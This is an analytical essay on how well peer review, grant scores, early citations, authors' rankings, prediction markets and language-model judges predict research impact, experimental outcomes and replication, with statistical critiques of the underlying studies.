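The largest study of journals, Card and DellaVigna's *What Do Editors Maximize?* (2020), covers about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Economists usually post drafts online before publication, so Card and DellaVigna could also count citations to rejected papers. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed those recommendations closely. The study's model accounts for the citations that publication itself brings. *What does peer review know?*, an article in New Things Under the Sun, a newsletter about research on innovation, adds that even among the papers these journals rejected, those with higher scores received more citations.

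A review score can predict average citations well and still predict a single paper's citations poorly. If scores and citations had a correlation of 0.2, with the usual spread of citations, a typical paper in the top tenth by score would get about 2.2 times as many citations as a typical paper in the bottom tenth. But the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen papers would get more citations only about 56% of the time.

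A well-known 2014 study by Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest. The three journals had rejected all of the 14 papers that were later cited most.

The rejection of the 14 most cited papers is weak evidence about reviewers, because editors had turned down 12 of them without sending them for review, in some cases perhaps because the topic belonged in a specialist journal. Chance could also explain the result, because the journals accepted so few papers. Someone who picked 62 of the 819 published papers at random would miss all of the top 14 about a third of the time. As New Things Under the Sun points out, the journals did accept the 15th most cited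 paper, and a random choice would also include about one of the top 15. So the journals may have been no better than chance at finding the most cited papers, but there is no evidence that they were worse.

Among manuscripts that reviewers scored, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. The correlation was weak for 89 rejected papers and too weak to rule out chance for 40 accepted ones.

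Teplitskiy and Bakanic found no significant relationship between review scores and 32 years of citations for 167 articles published around 1980 in the *American Sociological Review*. The correlation was −0.05, or 0.04 after they adjusted for topic. They used scores from the last round of review, when most reviewers were already satisfied with the revisions, so the range of scores was narrow.

They also read the reviews and found that reviewers hadn't been trying to predict impact. None of the reviews mentioned citations. About 20% of the positive comments and 6% of the negative ones concerned the choice of topic, while most of the others gave general impressions or assessed whether the argument was sound. Some reviewers may have left the editor to decide whether a paper was interesting. A model trained to imitate reviews like these would learn to check arguments, which is useful, but we'd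 have no reason to expect it to recognise important work.

### Why small studies miss the signal

A correlation from *n* papers has a standard error of roughly 1/√*n*. With 40 papers that is about 0.16, so a study could easily miss a true correlation of 0.15. The table shows the chance that a sample of each size would produce a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) if the true correlation were 0.15.

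| Papers | Sample of this size | Standard error | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Accepted by the medical journals | 0.16 | 15% |
| 89 | Reviewed and rejected by the medical journals | 0.11 | 29% |
| 167 | Sociology articles | 0.08 | 49% |
| 414 | Accepted by NeurIPS in 2014 | 0.05 | 87% |
| 30,000 | Economics submissions | 0.006 | nearly 100% |

A study needs about 350 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, and more than 3,000 for a correlation of 0.05. The sociology study would probably have missed a correlation of 0.15 about half the time, and its adjusted figure of 0.04 is compatible with anything from −0.11 to 0.19. The NeurIPS result is harder to dismiss, because a sample of 414 should usually have been enough to detect a correlation of 0.15.

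In very large samples, by contrast, a correlation can be statistically significant but too weak to be useful. Among 30,000 papers, even a correlation of 0.02 would be significant, but a judge whose scores correlated that weakly with citations would pick the more cited of two papers only 50.6% of the time. A developer testing a model reviewer should therefore look at the size of the correlation and its margin of error, not just whether it is significant.

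### Recent evidence from ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, is useful for this research because it also releases the scores of rejected papers. Xie, Jia and colleagues (*Are reviewer scores consistent with citations?*, 2024) weighted each score by the reviewer's confidence and found a positive correlation with citations, but considered it too weak for either measure to replace the other. Their data included both accepted papers (talks and posters) and rejected ones, so part of the correlation may come from the attention that accepted papers receive.

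Reviewers of rejected papers were more confident than reviewers of accepted ones, which complicates the NeurIPS result. A reviewer can be confident because a paper is clear or because it has an obvious mistake, and only the clear paper is likely to be cited.

Xie and colleagues also found that papers on which reviewers disagreed more tended to get more citations. This could be an argument for "golden tickets", which let one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a paper that the others dislike. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) tested that idea on papers rejected by ICLR, comparing the highest single score with the panel's average as ways of filling extra places. It favours the runners-up, the rejected papers with the highest average scores.

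*ReviewGuard* (2026) reports the highest recent correlation for human reviewers, though its own model did better. Among papers that were rejected at first and published later, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.49 with citations, more than twice the NeurIPS figure for rejected papers. The choice of papers can greatly affect this correlation. A sample with many highly cited papers, many rarely cited ones and few in between would raise it, because the papers in the middle are the hardest to rank. This is the reverse of range restriction, and a developer who tests a model only on papers from the two extremes will overestimate how well it would do on ordinary submissions.

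Review scores that predict citations may not predict other kinds of impact. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared ICLR review scores from 2017 to 2025 with a measure of disruptiveness, meaning how far a paper turns later research in a new direction. Among 8,586 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and disruptiveness was within 0.005 of zero. The narrower range of scores among accepted papers is unlikely to explain this, because the 13,716 rejected papers were on average just as disruptive as the accepted ones.

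### Early citations as a predictor

Citations from a paper's first few years predict its later citations much better than reviewers do, so the large role of luck in citations doesn't fully explain why reviewers predict them poorly. Abramo, D'Angelo and Reale (2019), in *Peer review vs bibliometrics*, compared the two predictors using 7,276 papers from Italy's first national research assessment. At least two experts had assessed each paper after publication, and it had received one of four grades. Abramo and colleagues worked out which grade each paper would have earned from its citations by January 2018, at least 14 years after publication.

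The experts' grades correlated with that later grade at 0.23. A score that combined early citations with the standing of the journal reached 0.45 one year after publication, 0.59 after two years and 0.68 after three. This early score predicted the later grade better than the experts did in all eight fields examined. The experts came closest in physics and did worst in agricultural and veterinary sciences.

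The comparison slightly favored the early score. Abramo and colleagues chose its weights to predict later citations, whereas the experts graded quality against international standards. The 2018 total also includes the early citations, and the score after one year relies partly on the journal, whose standing depends on earlier peer review. These problems probably don't explain the whole difference between 0.23 and 0.68.

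Some papers that were given the lowest grade eventually reached the highest. This happened to 24% of the papers the experts graded lowest, compared with 18% for the early citation score after one year. There were more such papers under the early score, 182 against 41, because the experts seldom gave the lowest grade. By the third year, the early score's rate had fallen to 5%.

In *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) compared citations from separate years to avoid counting the same citations twice. For 3,710 computational linguistics papers published in 2016, citations in the year of publication correlated with citations in 2017 at 0.80. The correlation fell steadily for later years, to 0.40 for 2023. Citations from 2017, the first full year, correlated with those from 2023 at 0.64. The pattern was similar for about a million biomedical papers.

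They found that the place of publication told them much less, with a correlation of at most 0.14 for any venue in computational linguistics. That isn't a direct measure of review scores, and a yes-or-no label such as "appeared at this conference" can't correlate as highly as a count, especially when it applies to few papers. A comparison of groups avoids this difficulty. Among papers from 2016, those with at least 20 citations in the following year averaged 56 citations in their fourth year, compared with 30 for papers in *Science* and 28 for papers in *Nature*. (The group with 20 or more is very select, at about 2% of all the papers.)

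Part of the reason early citations predict later ones has nothing to do with quality. Researchers find papers through other papers' reference lists, so early citations lead to more. Early citations also arrive too late for a research judge, which has to score the work before anyone has read it. They may be most useful for testing a judge. A developer could check a model's scores against citations after one or two years, instead of waiting ten, and have a fair idea of how the longer test would turn out.

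### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their work better than any reviewer. In *How to Find Fantastic Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked people who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank them by quality, which kept them from calling all their papers excellent. 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers, and the researchers had usable citation counts over 16 months for 1,527 of those papers.

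The papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. Su and colleagues compared these rankings with review scores. Among accepted papers, authors' highest-ranked papers averaged 27.4 citations and their lowest-ranked 13.8. When the researchers divided the same authors' papers by final review score instead, the averages were 25.6 and 17.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among rejected papers, the averages were 11.9 and 6.3 by authors' ranking but 9.8 and 8.8 by review score.

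For accepted papers, though, the advantage of authors' rankings over review scores may come from a single paper, the most cited, with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but it had a lower review score than their other submissions. With 280 authors, this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it is in. If reviewers had scored it highest, the gap in average citations for review scores would have grown from 7.9 to nearly 15, wider than the 13.5 for authors' rankings. The medians were the same under both methods, at 8 citations for the better group and 6 for the worse. Range restriction also puts the scores at a disadvantage here, because the conference had already used them to select these papers.

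The result for rejected papers is more convincing. The rejected papers that authors ranked highest had a median of 3 citations, compared with 2 for those they ranked lowest. When the papers were grouped by review score instead, the highest-scored ones had a lower median than the lowest-scored ones.

Authors also did well at identifying the most cited papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 18 had at least one author who ranked them first, while 14 had the higher review scores. The sample is small, and an author with only two papers has to rank one of them first, so about half of such papers would come first even if authors ranked them at random.

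Authors may also have helped their favourites succeed, for instance by giving more talks about them. Su and colleagues checked that self-citations and the date of the first preprint did not explain the difference, but authors can promote a paper in other ways. Since each author ranks only their own work, a conference can't use the rankings to decide which of two authors has written the better paper.

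## Comparing judgements of proposals and ideas with the work that followed

Reviewers of a finished paper can see whether the experiment worked, but reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, how well the team will carry it out and what they will change. Suppose a project's value is the sum of three independent parts with equal variances: the idea, the execution and luck. If a reviewer judged ideas perfectly but couldn't predict the other two parts, the correlation between their scores and the projects' value would be 1/√3, or about 0.58.

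Judging plans is also the closest human parallel to rewarding an AI system for its hypotheses. In both cases the score comes before the work, and most low-scoring ideas are never carried out. But an AI reviewer, unlike a human one, may have only the text, without the applicant's record.

### NIH scores and later citations

In the largest test of grant review, published in 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 projects that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008 through its main research grant, the R01. They counted the publications that acknowledged each grant, the citations to those publications and the resulting patents. Each proposal had a percentile score, which ranks it against others that the same committee reviewed, with 0 as the best. According to New Things Under the Sun, proposals with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents.

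Among applicants with similar records whose proposals went to the same committee in the same year, those who scored about ten points worse went on to produce 7% fewer publications and receive 15% fewer citations. They also produced 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%.

Li and Agha also tested whether reviewers were just rewarding famous applicants. The difference in citations was 20% before they adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, and 15% afterwards. Further adjustments for career stage, earlier grants and institution hardly changed it. So an applicant's publication record could account for about a quarter of the original difference. Much of the rest may come from the proposal itself, which is encouraging for a judge that sees only a proposal.

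Scores were most informative among the very best-scoring proposals. These produced about twice as many papers in the top 0.1% as proposals at the 10th percentile, while proposals at the 20th and 30th percentiles had almost the same results. New Things Under the Sun considers even the doubling modest. A proposal at the 10th percentile is close to the average funded one, so highly accurate reviewers might have achieved roughly a tenfold difference.

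### Levels or logarithms

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant with more citations than the median and one with fewer, the first had the better score only 54% of the time. Among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% had no citations. Only scores of 2 or better stood out clearly from the rest. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of proposals and let a lottery choose among them.

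New Things Under the Sun guesses that the two teams disagree because they measured citations differently. Li and Agha's model used percentage differences, so a fall from 1,000 citations to 850 counted the same as a fall from 100 to 85. Fang and colleagues used raw counts. The median grant had 116 citations, but the mean was 291 and the standard deviation 574, so a few very highly cited grants dominate the raw counts. New Things Under the Sun prefers logarithms for data this uneven, but thinks the scores are not very informative under either method.

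A rough calculation supports that. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of 0.09 between scores and raw citations. If citations follow a lognormal distribution with the average and spread given above, the correlation would be about 0.14 on a log scale, and scores would explain about 2% of the variation instead of 0.8%.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as useful prediction. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point difference therefore corresponds to 96 fewer citations, a third of the average grant's total. As with papers, the scores can predict citations on average and still be nearly useless for predicting how a single grant will turn out.

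Their finding that scores from 3 to 20 are indistinguishable is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on comparing each score with every worse one, including its immediate neighbour. With roughly 5,000 grants at each score and a standard deviation of about 600 citations, the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of about 12 citations, which is more than the 9.6 they would expect to find. The comparison would therefore usually miss even a steady decline in citations as scores worsen.

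Fang and colleagues also point out that scores could look more predictive than they are, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective. Recent grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, whether or not reviewers can predict impact. This could affect Fang and colleagues' own raw correlation, but it doesn't explain Li and Agha's result, which held when they compared grants from the same year and committee.

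Range restriction, by contrast, lowers the correlation. The scores in Fang and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of 5.6, compared with 29 for percentile ranks across all applications. If citations fell at the same rate over the whole range, the correlation for all applications would be about 0.41. That is probably too high, since Li and Agha found that the relationship flattens below the top, but it shows that we can infer little about the other four-fifths of applications from a correlation of 0.09 among the best fifth.

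Smaller studies have given mixed results. Fang and colleagues cite two that found no correlation, one of just over 400 renewed grants and the other of 1,492 grants from a heart and lung institute. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, a later analysis of 6,873 grants from the same institute, found a modest association between better scores and papers in the most-cited tenth of their topic and year.

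### Projects that only the stimulus funded

In 2009 a US stimulus law gave the NIH an unexpected $10.4 billion. Some of it went to proposals that reviewers had rated well but that fell below the funding cutoff. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared 2,790 of these projects with 9,866 that had won ordinary funding under the same calls for proposals.

Among projects that published anything, 7% of the ordinary ones and 4% of the stimulus ones produced a paper in the most-cited 5%. If projects with no publications are included, the figures are about 5% and 2.5%. But R01s, which support larger and better-developed projects, made up 62% of the ordinary group and only 37% of the stimulus group. Between projects in the same call for proposals, the gap was 2.2 percentage points.

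The gaps in publications and citations were at least as large among projects that began in the same five months, so the stimulus projects' later start and shorter time to publish don't explain the difference.

Park and colleagues had no access to review scores, so they could only compare whole groups. The ordinary group includes the best proposals the NIH received. The result therefore doesn't show whether reviewers could distinguish a proposal just above the funding line from one just below it, where most arguments about grant decisions arise.

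The differences almost disappeared once Park and colleagues accounted for factors such as team size, recent funding and the institution's record. They suggest that the NIH may have little insight beyond these visible features, but this is hard to accept because they measured team size by counting the authors on a project's publications. A project that went well and produced more papers would also appear to have a larger team, so adjusting for team size could remove part of the success that reviewers had correctly predicted.

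### What data on funded projects cannot show

Studies of funded projects can't show how many excellent proposals the funder rejected. Following up the rejected ones wouldn't fully solve the problem, because many never go ahead, and those that go ahead lack the money that helped the funded projects produce papers.

Li and Agha think it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejects its best proposals, because among the funded ones, better scores went with better results. Their argument holds only if this pattern continues below the funding line. The only evidence from far below it comes from the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, where *worse* scores went with more citations. But officials had picked these proposals in spite of their scores, presumably for good reasons, so we can learn little from them about ordinary proposals with the same scores.

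A grant's publications are also an imperfect measure of the proposal, because researchers often change direction after they win a grant and may publish work that wasn't in the proposal. Reviewers who correctly rated a plan as mediocre can then seem wrong because a good scientist went on to do something better.

A funder could learn much more by funding a random sample of the proposals it would normally reject. Similarly, a developer who tests only the ideas that an AI research judge scores highest can't find out which good ideas the judge missed.

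### Carrying out 43 research ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) came close to this design by assigning ideas to researchers at random. The ideas came from their earlier study, in which experts scored proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them. All were about new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as safety, coding and factual accuracy.

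For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea on a topic they had chosen, without knowing its source. Nineteen received an idea by a person and 24 one by the AI system. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10, and the correlation between an idea's scores before and after somebody carried it out.

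| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Correlation, AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Correlation, human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly further on each and ended up lower. Their effectiveness rating, for example, fell by 1.88 points, while that of the human ideas fell by 0.05.

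We can't conclude that the human ideas were better in the end. When each idea counts once, none of the final differences is statistically significant. Most become significant if all 181 reviews count separately, but reviewers of the same project judged the same results, so that method exaggerates the evidence.

The correlations suggest that the first reviewers had little idea which projects would turn out well, but the estimates are very imprecise. Combining the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.02 for the overall score, with a plausible range from −0.30 to 0.33. That range includes both zero and the correlation of 0.22 between scores and citations for the rejected NeurIPS papers. These correlations also don't capture the reviewers' biggest mistake, which was to rate the AI ideas as a group above the human ones.

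### Why the AI ideas scored too high

Si and colleagues compared the written comments from the two rounds. Before the work began, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and asked how exciting that would be. One wrote that a proposal would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments worked, but that it was hard to predict whether they would. After the work was done, nearly all the reviewers discussed the results. They also noticed missing comparisons, poor choices of metric and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

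AI plans were also more likely to include work that nobody had the budget to do. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer of the plan said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution in six of the 24 AI projects and in none of the human ones. Leaving out those six made the AI ideas' decline slightly larger, so the substitution can't be the main reason for it.

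Reviewers can give a plan credit for a step that is never carried out, and a model grading plans against a rubric could do the same. Another AI proposal planned to use a dataset that doesn't exist. Software can easily check whether a dataset exists, but a reviewer has to wait for the experiment to find out whether the method works.

The AI system in this study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how good a current model's ideas are. The difficulty of judging untested ideas is more likely to remain, since it also affected the human ideas.

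### Later studies with newer models

Newer models can carry out many ideas themselves, which makes this kind of test much cheaper. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had models propose improvements to two machine learning tasks and used GPT-5 to write and run the code. Between 42% and 78% of the ideas ran successfully, depending on the task and the model that proposed them. The best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, beat the standard solution on both tasks, but the best of 50 can be good even if the average is poor.

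Whether an idea ran also depended on which model implemented it. On one of the tasks, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when the same model implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. A failed run may therefore reflect how well the two models work together rather than the quality of the idea.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics papers with human ones, assessing ideas and execution separately. The human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on idea quality and 0.90 higher on execution. Like Si and colleagues, it found that the AI's ideas were a weakness, but it also measured idea quality by assessment rather than by later outcomes.

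Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, gave a judge 26 pairs of descriptions. Each pair contained the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it look up related papers did not prevent this. A judge choosing at random could also have produced a 16 to 10 split, and some of the rewrites might have worked better than the originals. Still, a judge that reads only the text can't give an idea credit for the problems its authors found and fixed while testing it.

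### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Forecasting an experiment's result is narrower than judging whether the experiment is worth doing, but the answer is much easier to check. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two methods from conference papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, that is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.75, far above any correlation in the studies of review scores.

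Before this training, GPT-4.1 was right only 52% of the time, and other leading models of the period did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under their rule. They asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked it wrong if the answers disagreed. The untrained models may have had some ability to compare the ideas, but their answers may have depended too much on the order, so part of the gain from training may have been greater consistency.

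Twenty-five experts in language processing attempted 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% for the trained model. The difference is only seven pairs, which could be due to chance. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, which is not much more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

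Published results may also be easier to predict than new ones. Authors seldom publish a method that loses to the alternatives, so a model could do well by recognising which idea was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts and found that accuracy was much the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest other features that might reveal the winner, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81% when a feature pointed to the right idea and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one, so the model didn't depend entirely on any of these shortcuts.

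The best check used 33 then-unpublished comparisons from Si and colleagues' project. The model predicted whether each new idea would beat an existing method, and it was right in 63.6% of cases. With so few comparisons, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 78%. If most of the new ideas failed, a judge that always picked the existing method would also have scored above 50%. Wen and colleagues suggest using their model as a reward for systems that generate ideas, but this result alone is too weak to justify that.

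*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected a larger training set of 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards and used it to train much smaller models for the same task.

### Predicting laboratory results

Forecasting is harder in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. The models could not search the web. They answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20% correctly. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which made up 40% of the test, would alone have given an overall score of 10% to 13%.

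Unlike the models, experts knew which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

This difference matters more in practice than a few points of average accuracy. A laboratory could skip the experiments whose results its experts can predict and spend its money on the others, but it couldn't use the models' ratings to choose which experiments to skip. However, the models scored higher on the questions that people rated as predictable, so a developer could have an expert decide which questions to give to the model.

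*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models a series of results from published biology studies and asked directly for the probability that a hypothesis was true. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). If 30% of hypotheses are true, a forecaster who always says 30% gets 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 without reading any evidence. Both open-weight and leading commercial models did about as well as a forecaster who always gives the base rate, and they were consistently underconfident. Training again helped a great deal. A specialised model called Ibis0 was 2.5 times as efficient as the best general model at choosing which experiment to do next.

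Results are more encouraging for experiments on people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulated participants responded in the same direction as the real ones, but the size of the effect could be wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to decide which treatments to try on real groups.

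### Simple baselines and chance

To be useful, a forecast must beat a simple rule, such as predicting that the latest value will stay the same. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to forecast the later results of training runs. Across all its sources of data, no forecaster beat this rule. The models beat it on two sources and did worse on two others. When a run had stopped improving, they tended to forecast gains that did not happen.

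Random variation also limits how accurate any forecast can be. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement in AI systems, repeated each of 24 machine learning experiments nine times with different random starting points. The results varied so much that even a perfect forecaster would typically be wrong by about a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next. Developers should estimate this variation before attributing an AI judge's errors to poor judgement.

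Finally, some systems forecast the results of many hypotheses but fully test only the most promising ones. As *rTaste* (2026) points out, nobody checks the other forecasts at full scale, the same gap as in the studies of funded grants.

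## Checking whether reviewers can tell which findings replicate

A paper can receive hundreds of citations for a finding that isn't true. Replication tests the finding itself. Since 2015, large teams have tried to replicate hundreds of published results, mostly in psychology, economics and other social sciences.

### How a replication project works

The organisers choose journals and years, select papers by fixed rules, and usually take one central finding from each. A new team then repeats the study on new participants, typically with a larger sample, and stays as close as it can to the original method. The original authors can comment on the plan before data collection starts. The usual definition of success is a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were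 no real effect.)

By this definition, a true finding can fail to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, which repeated 100 psychology studies, aimed for about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. But published effects tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results and a study is more likely to get one when chance exaggerates the effect. If the real effect was half the published size, a replication planned this way would detect it only about 37% of the time.

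Camerer and colleagues allowed for this in their 2018 project on 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. If the first round of data didn't show the effect, they collected more, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

### Results of the large projects

In the 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one in the same direction, according to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*. The success rate was 62% in the *Nature* and *Science* project and 61% in a project on 18 economics experiments.

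The largest and most varied test is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a US defence research programme that published its main results in 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About 49% of the papers replicated, or 55% of the claims, counting each claim once. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Success rates did not differ detectably between disciplines.

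Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 definitions of successful replication, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. The most generous definition pools the original data with the new data, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original estimate to fall within the replication's margin of error, and an exaggerated estimate will often fall outside it even when the effect is real.

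One replication often can't settle whether a finding is true. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) studied these definitions at the sample sizes typical of SCORE and found that none could reliably settle this from one original study and one replication. The success rate over 164 papers is therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one of them, and a model trained on the individual results would learn from some wrong answers.

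### What the success rate says about review

Reviewers had approved nearly all of these papers, and about half failed to replicate. Nobody tested the papers that reviewers rejected, so we can't tell from this failure rate whether reviewers can recognise a sound finding.

The replication rate of a journal's published papers doesn't show how well its reviewers can tell which findings replicate, because the rate also depends on what was submitted. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and accepts 200, of which 100 would replicate. If 500 of the submissions would replicate, the journal accepted a fifth of those and a fifth of the rest, so its reviewers did no better than chance. If only 200 would replicate, it accepted half of those and an eighth of the rest, so its reviewers were quite good.

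Comparing journals only partly solves this problem. Journals with a high impact factor (the average number of citations to their recent papers) tend to be more selective, so if reviewers selected for soundness, papers in these journals might replicate more often. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, found that papers in high-impact journals replicated somewhat less often, although the evidence for a difference was inconclusive. Journals also receive different submissions, so even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to reviewers.

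### Asking experts to forecast replications

Researchers can predict fairly well which findings will replicate when asked. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts of 103 findings from four projects. Forecasters first answered a survey about each finding's chance of replicating, then traded contracts in a prediction market. Each contract paid out only if the finding replicated, so a final price of 0.70 can be read as a forecast of about a 70% chance of replication.

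The table counts a forecast of 50% or more as a prediction of success. The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting whichever outcome was more common in that project.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market forecast | Markets right | Surveys right | Always predicting the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
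| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, and average survey answers at 0.56. Both are far above the correlations between review scores and citations. But the forecasters were too optimistic, so their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Market prices predicted that 31 findings would fail to replicate, and 28 of them did fail, but so did 25 of the other 72.

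These forecasts came from crowds, and averaging many answers removes a lot of individual error. The surveys collected about 72 answers per finding, whereas a paper usually has two to four reviewers. The forecasters also saw the plan for each replication, including its chance of detecting the effect. A single reviewer with only the paper would probably do worse.

SCORE repeated the exercise on 3,000 papers using two methods, markets and structured group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, each method would rate the first higher 76% of the time. That is well above the pairwise accuracy of about 56% that corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, but the estimate is rough because it is based on only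 37 outcomes.

### What the forecasters may be using

The original p-value contains much of the information experts need to predict whether a finding will replicate. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with higher p-values. These rates imply that about 46 of the 103 findings had p-values of 0.005 or less. Someone who predicted that only those findings would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the prediction markets.

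Other comparisons give a similar result. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that a forecast based only on p-values was right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the final market price. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared market forecasts with a simple statistical measure called predictive power and found Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.220 for the markets and 0.216 for predictive power.

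Experts seem to know something beyond the statistics. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy adjusted for the statistical power of the original studies, market prices still predicted replication. Forecasters may draw on what they know about a study's topic, its authors or earlier failed replications.

None of this helps much with an untested hypothesis, which has no p-value yet. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* had 39 participants forecast the results for 22 new hypotheses and found little evidence that they could do so accurately. The sample was small, but someone judging an AI system's new hypotheses would also have no test results to go on. Accuracy on published findings is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would do on new ideas.

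### What reviewers can detect and what the form asks

If experts can spot many findings that won't replicate, reviewers may have recommended those papers partly because they were asked for an overall score rather than a forecast of replication. An overall score combines soundness with originality, importance and clarity. A reviewer who gives a finding a 40% chance of holding up might still recommend the paper, because the finding would matter a great deal if it were true. A weak correlation between review scores and replication would then reflect what reviewers were asked to rate as well as their ability.

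The original reviewers might not have forecast as well as the markets did. The psychology papers in the 2015 project came out in 2008, and the forecasters traded in 2012 and 2014, after several years of debate about unreliable research. A journal could test this by asking reviewers for a probability of replication alongside the usual score, then replicating a random sample of both accepted and rejected papers.

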